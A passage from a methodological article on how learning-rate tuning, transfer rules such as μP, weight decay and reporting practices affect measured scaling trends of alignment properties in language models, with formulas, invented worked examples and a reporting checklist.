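5. Repeat the winning settings with several new seeds. A run that wins a search often wins partly by luck, so its original score is a biased estimate.
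6. Refit the trend without the smallest model.
7. Control for general capability.

The number of sizes limits how small an artifact the study can detect. Canale gives a formula for the precision of a fitted slope. For $m$ sizes spread evenly over $R$ factors of ten, the 95% margin of error on a slope per tenfold increase in size is

$$h = \frac{t_{m-2}\,\sigma}{R}\sqrt{\frac{12(m-1)}{m(m+1)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical distance of the points from the line and $t_{m-2}$ is a multiplier that shrinks as the number of sizes grows. Five sizes over a factor of 100 give a margin of about $2\sigma$. If scores scatter by 3 percentage points around the line, the slope is therefore uncertain by 6 points in either direction. Seven sizes over the same range reduce that to about 4.4.

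One failing model at the end of the size range can distort the fitted slope, as Qwen2.5-0.5B did in Canale's pilot, so it is important to refit without the smallest model. If refitting changes the slope a lot, the sweep at the smallest size helps show whether poor settings or the model's own weakness caused the failure.

For the capability check, Domingues and colleagues flag models that seem highly misaligned but have also lost more than five percentage points on capability tests. Two of their eight models, Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B, lost more than that, while the other six lost at most 1.7 points. Canale recommends statistically removing the part of each safety score that a capability score predicts, then looking for a trend in the remainder.

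With one model per size, capability and size usually rise together, so adjusting for capability can hardly separate their effects. The sweep helps here too, since it produces models of the same size with different capabilities. But size may affect the property by increasing capability, in which case the adjustment removes part of a real effect. Researchers should report the trend with and without the adjustment.

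### The artifact share

Dividing the optimization artifact by the fixed-recipe slope gives the artifact share:

$$\text{artifact share} = 1-\frac{s_{\text{tuned}}}{s_{\text{fixed}}}$$

The slopes below are invented and give the change in misaligned answers, in percentage points, per tenfold increase in size.

| Invented case | Fixed slope | Tuned slope | Artifact | Artifact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
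| Tuning removes part of the trend | 10 | 4 | 6 | 60% |
| Tuning removes all of it | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| Tuning reveals a steeper trend | 4 | 10 | −6 | −150% |
| Tuning reverses the trend | 4 | −4 | 8 | 200% |
| Both slopes are close to zero | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | −200% |

The share is easy to interpret only between 0 and 100%. A negative share means poor tuning was hiding part of the trend, and a share above 100% means the trend changes direction. In the last row, a one-point difference produces a large percentage, even though both slopes may be zero. In such cases, researchers should report the artifact in points and omit the share.

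Even a share of 60% can be very uncertain. If both slopes in the first row have a margin of error of 3 points and their errors are independent, the share could range from about 28% to 92%. Resampling the sizes and seeds many times, and repeating the choice of settings each time, gives a fairer interval.

The share also depends on which recipe supplies the fixed curve, although it doesn't in the invented example from the start. There, larger models looked better at a learning rate of 1e-4 and worse at 1e-3, but the share is 100% in both cases because the tuned slope is zero. A replication would naturally use the original paper's recipe for the fixed curve.

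The same calculation works for loss. In a fine-tuning experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, the exponent fell from 0.51 to 0.33 after tuning, a drop of about 35%.

### Transfer rules

Tuning small models and extrapolating to large ones can make a full sweep unnecessary. The best-known transfer rule is maximal update parameterization (μP). Each unit in a hidden layer sums inputs from the whole width of the network, so if all the weights move together, the sum changes more in a wide network than in a narrow one. With Adam-type optimizers, μP therefore scales the hidden layers' learning rate in inverse proportion to the width. The embedding layer keeps its rate because it looks up a vector for each token and doesn't sum over the width. A researcher who finds that a learning rate of 1e-2 works at width 256 would use 2.5e-3 for the hidden layers at width 1,024 and keep 1e-2 for the embedding layer.

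μP isn't the only setup that allows this. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, trained tens of thousands of models at fourteen sizes up to 26.8B parameters. They compared four parameterizations, which are sets of rules for how initial weights, multipliers and learning rates change with width. All four allowed hyperparameters to transfer. With Adam, the best results came from the standard parameterization with a separate learning rate for each type of layer. The embedding rate stayed constant, and the others fell in proportion to width.

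In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) also trace most of μP's advantage to the embedding layer. They list four differences between μP and a standard setup and trained models with all 16 combinations. Raising the embedding layer's learning rate alone made the standard setup's hyperparameters transfer about as well as μP's. When that rate shrank as width increased, training became unstable.

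In larger mixture-of-experts models, however, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* that tuning a separate learning rate for each of four parts of the network, including the embeddings, gained almost nothing over one well-chosen rate. Their search started from a rate that was already well tuned, which may have left little to gain. They fitted a formula for the single rate on models of 550M to 3B parameters. At 4B and 12B, with 500B training tokens, models that used the formula scored higher on two exam benchmarks than models that used μP.

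### Why weight decay matters for transfer

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, question why μP works at all. Let $W$ be a layer's weights and $Y$ its output. One training step changes the output by

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta Y\rVert}{\lVert Y\rVert} = \rho\,\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert}$$

where $\rho$ measures how closely the update lines up with the layer's inputs, compared with the weights themselves. μP assumes that $\rho$ grows as the square root of the width, so it makes relative weight changes smaller in wider networks. When Kosson and colleagues measured $\rho$ in Llama-style models, it soon fell to about 1 at every width. For most of training, wide and narrow networks therefore need relative weight changes of the same size.

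With weight decay, the relative weight change settles over a long run at a level proportional to $\sqrt{\gamma\lambda}$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. If μP divides $\gamma$ by 4 and leaves $\lambda$ alone, the relative change halves. If $\lambda$ also rises fourfold, the relative change stays the same. Kosson and colleagues found good transfer only with this second version. They conclude that μP acts mainly as extra warmup, which a stronger warmup schedule can largely replace. Yang and colleagues similarly argue for transferring an effective learning rate that combines the learning rate with weight decay.

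A paper that reports only "μP, weight decay 0.1" is therefore ambiguous, because readers can't tell whether the effective decay changed with width.

Chen and colleagues describe two ways of initializing and scaling adapters for which the best learning rate doesn't depend on rank. In theory, the best rate is inversely proportional to model width for one and to the square root of width for the other. If width grows fourfold, the first rate should be divided by four and the second by two.

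### How fitted formulas fail

Some researchers fit a formula to the best learning rates they find and extrapolate it. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal LR and Batch Size*, the blogger lucaslingle did this with 1,456 models of 46M to 872M parameters. The models used query-key normalization and independent weight decay, which the blogger hoped would prevent the fourfold error of an earlier formula. The new formula predicted a best learning rate of about 4e-4 for a 4.7B model trained on 100B tokens. In the test, the loss eventually began to rise at every rate above about 1e-4, so the prediction was again at least four times too high.

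The test model was only about five times larger than the largest model in the fit, but it trained on nearly 100 times more data, so the extrapolation in data may be the main problem. An error of this size could matter for an alignment trend. In the invented example from the start, a learning rate that is off by a factor of four adds 7 points to the share of bad answers.

A fitted formula for the best learning rate is only safe to use with the rest of its training setup, because formulas from different setups can differ even on whether the best rate rises or falls with more data. Ten times more data doubles the best rate in the formula from *Predictable Scale* but cuts it by a factor of 2.2 in the formula from Zhou and colleagues. Part of the reason is probably batch size, which grows with the data in the first formula and stays at 4M tokens in the second.

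Kalra and Barkeshli propose three measures for judging a transfer rule:

- how accurately a simple formula predicts the loss across widths and learning rates
- whether an error in the predicted rate costs more or less as models grow
- how much loss the parameterization gives up at large widths, compared with the best alternative

A training choice can improve one measure and worsen another. In one set of experiments, weight decay made the loss easier to predict but made errors in the learning rate more harmful when data grew with model size.

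Given these failures, researchers should check any transferred learning rate at the largest size by also training at half and double that rate. If the transferred rate performs best, the rule has probably worked. If either of the other two performs better, the transferred rate is not optimal.

### Learning-rate sensitivity

A related measure shows how much a mistake in the learning rate matters at each size. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, define learning-rate sensitivity as

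$$S(N)=\operatorname{average}_{\gamma}\Big[\min\big(\ell(N,\gamma),\,\ell_0\big)-\ell^*(N)\Big]$$

Here $\ell(N,\gamma)$ is the final validation loss with learning rate $\gamma$, $\ell^*(N)$ is the lowest loss at any of the seven tested rates from 3e-4 to 3e-1, and $\ell_0$ is the loss before training. Replacing any loss above $\ell_0$ with $\ell_0$ keeps a diverged run from making the average infinite.

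Suppose three learning rates give a small model losses of 3.0, 3.1 and 3.3. Its sensitivity is the average of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, or about 0.13. A larger model reaches 2.5 and 2.7 at the first two rates and diverges at the third, so we count its third loss as 10.4, its loss before training. Its sensitivity is the average of 0, 0.2 and 7.9, which is 2.7. Nearly all of that comes from one failed run, so the measure depends heavily on whether the range includes rates at which the model diverges.

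Wortsman and colleagues found that sensitivity to the learning rate rises with model size, and faster with depth than with width. Query-key normalization lowered it enough for a 1.2B model to train at a learning rate of 0.3, but sensitivity still rose with size. Longer warmup and independent weight decay also reduced it. μP kept the best learning rate stable across sizes but improved neither the loss nor the sensitivity. The measure isn't meaningful when a change to the method alters what the learning rate does, so it can't always be used to compare optimizers.

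The method needs a slight change for an alignment property, because neither a high nor a low score shows that a model is well trained. A researcher can instead take the range of scores at each size, across all learning rates at which the model meets the minimum task performance. Re-tuning within those rates can change the score gap between the smallest and largest models by at most the sum of their two ranges.

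Suppose the largest model gives 12 points more misaligned answers than the smallest, and changing the learning rate shifts one model's score by up to 3 points and the other's by up to 2. The gap is then at least 7 points, whichever of the tested rates each model uses. In Yano and colleagues' TruthfulQA results, by contrast, the two ranges add up to far more than the gap between the sizes, so the whole gap might disappear with a different choice of tested rates.

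### Stopping weak runs early

Sweeps take less compute if researchers stop the worst runs early. Mahadik and colleagues ranked preference-training settings after about 30% of training and compared those rankings with the final rankings on all eleven benchmarks. The correlations were 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63 from the smallest model to the largest. For the 4B model, the top-ranked setting at that point also ranked first at the end.

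Training all nine settings to 30% and finishing only the best two takes as much compute as 4.1 full runs, instead of 9. But the early ranking was least reliable at 14B, where saving compute matters most, so it makes sense to finish more candidates there. Algorithms that use earlier results to choose the next setting can save more compute, but they beat random search only with a fairly large budget.

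Partial runs are suitable for choosing settings by task performance, but the final measurement of the alignment property needs complete runs. Misalignment can appear late in training, as it did in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code.

### Existing checklists and protocols

The checklist in *(Mis)Fitting* by Li and colleagues covers the form of the scaling law, the training setup, the collection of data from trained models, and the curve fitting. Its items include the number and range of models, the data, how parameters and compute are counted, and the choice of hyperparameters. Papers often omit such details. Of the 51 papers in the survey, 15 don't describe how they counted compute or parameters.

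The checklist makes poor tuning easier to notice, but it doesn't require tuning.

Canale's protocol calls for at least five model sizes spanning a factor of 100, all trained on the same data with the same recipe. It starts from base models so that every size can get the same alignment training. It excludes models too weak for the test, and it limits how much capability a model may lose and how often it may refuse harmless requests.

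The protocol also covers a confound that tuning can't remove. An attacker or judge of fixed strength may find a smaller share of a stronger model's failures, which would make larger models look safer than they are. Canale therefore recommends measuring each trend twice, once with a fixed attacker and once with an attacker that grows with the model. No one has yet run the full protocol, and Canale's own two studies use reduced versions of it.

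The protocol's main gap is that it uses the same recipe at every size without tuning it for each. Giving every size a learning rate of 1e-4 avoids deliberately favouring one, but that rate may still suit a 7B model better than a 0.5B one. A better comparison would keep the protocol's data, measures and targets the same at every size, and search for the learning rate and training length separately at each.

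### The cost of tuning each size

Tuning the largest model often takes too much compute, but the smaller models take far less. Suppose five sizes are evenly spaced on a log scale across a factor of 100, all train on the same data, and the compute for a run is proportional to model size. Trying nine settings at each of the four smaller sizes then takes as much compute as 4.1 runs of the largest model. At the largest size, trying three learning rates for 30% of a run each and finishing only the best takes the equivalent of another 1.6 runs. The whole study takes about four times as much compute as one run per size, before any extra seeds.

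Pretraining data usually grow with the model, so small runs need even less compute relative to large ones, and the same plan takes about 2.3 times as much compute as one run per size.

Many alignment studies use fine-tuning, which takes little compute to repeat. The 67 main runs in Canale's pilot took 68 GPU-hours in total, so repeating them at four other learning rates would take roughly 270. The preference-training study by Mahadik and colleagues used far more, about 8,500 GPU-hours for training and 3,400 for evaluation. They released their results, so other researchers can test tuning methods on them without repeating the training.

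Researchers who can't afford any of this can still publish a useful result if they describe it as a trend under one recipe.

### Models as users meet them

Another objection is that people only use finished models. If developers always change the training recipe as models grow, then scaling in practice includes those changes, and a tuned curve describes models that nobody uses.

This is a good reason to study released models when the question is about those models. De Marez and colleagues did so, and part of their analysis includes a separate term for each model family, which removes differences that affect a whole family equally. The term can't remove changes that a developer made between a family's small and large models, but someone choosing a model doesn't need to remove them.

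The objection is weaker when the trend is used to predict future models, because developers keep changing their recipes. It also doesn't apply to many experiments on emergent misalignment and poisoning, where researchers chose the fine-tuning recipe themselves and nobody uses the resulting models.

The tuned curve also fits this view of scaling, and it is closer to real practice than a single recipe for every size. Researchers can change the recipe with size, as developers do, as long as they choose the settings by the same criterion each time.

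### What to report

A paper that claims an alignment property changes with model size should report at least:

- the parameter count at each size, with and without embeddings, and the number of parameters in use per token for mixture-of-experts models
- the data, training tokens, steps and batch size at each size
- the peak learning rate, schedule and warmup at each size
- the weight decay, and whether the learning rate multiplies it
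- for adapters, the rank, scaling and initialization
- any restart, skipped data, distillation or stability trick that only some sizes received
- how the researchers chose each setting, including the source and tested range of any transfer rule, or the full grid and criterion of any search
- which winning settings were at the edge of the grid
- the alignment score for every setting tried, including those that lost
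- task performance, training loss and a general capability score beside each alignment score
- the number of seeds at each size and the spread between them
- the slope with and without the smallest model
- whether the claim is about released products, one training recipe or size itself
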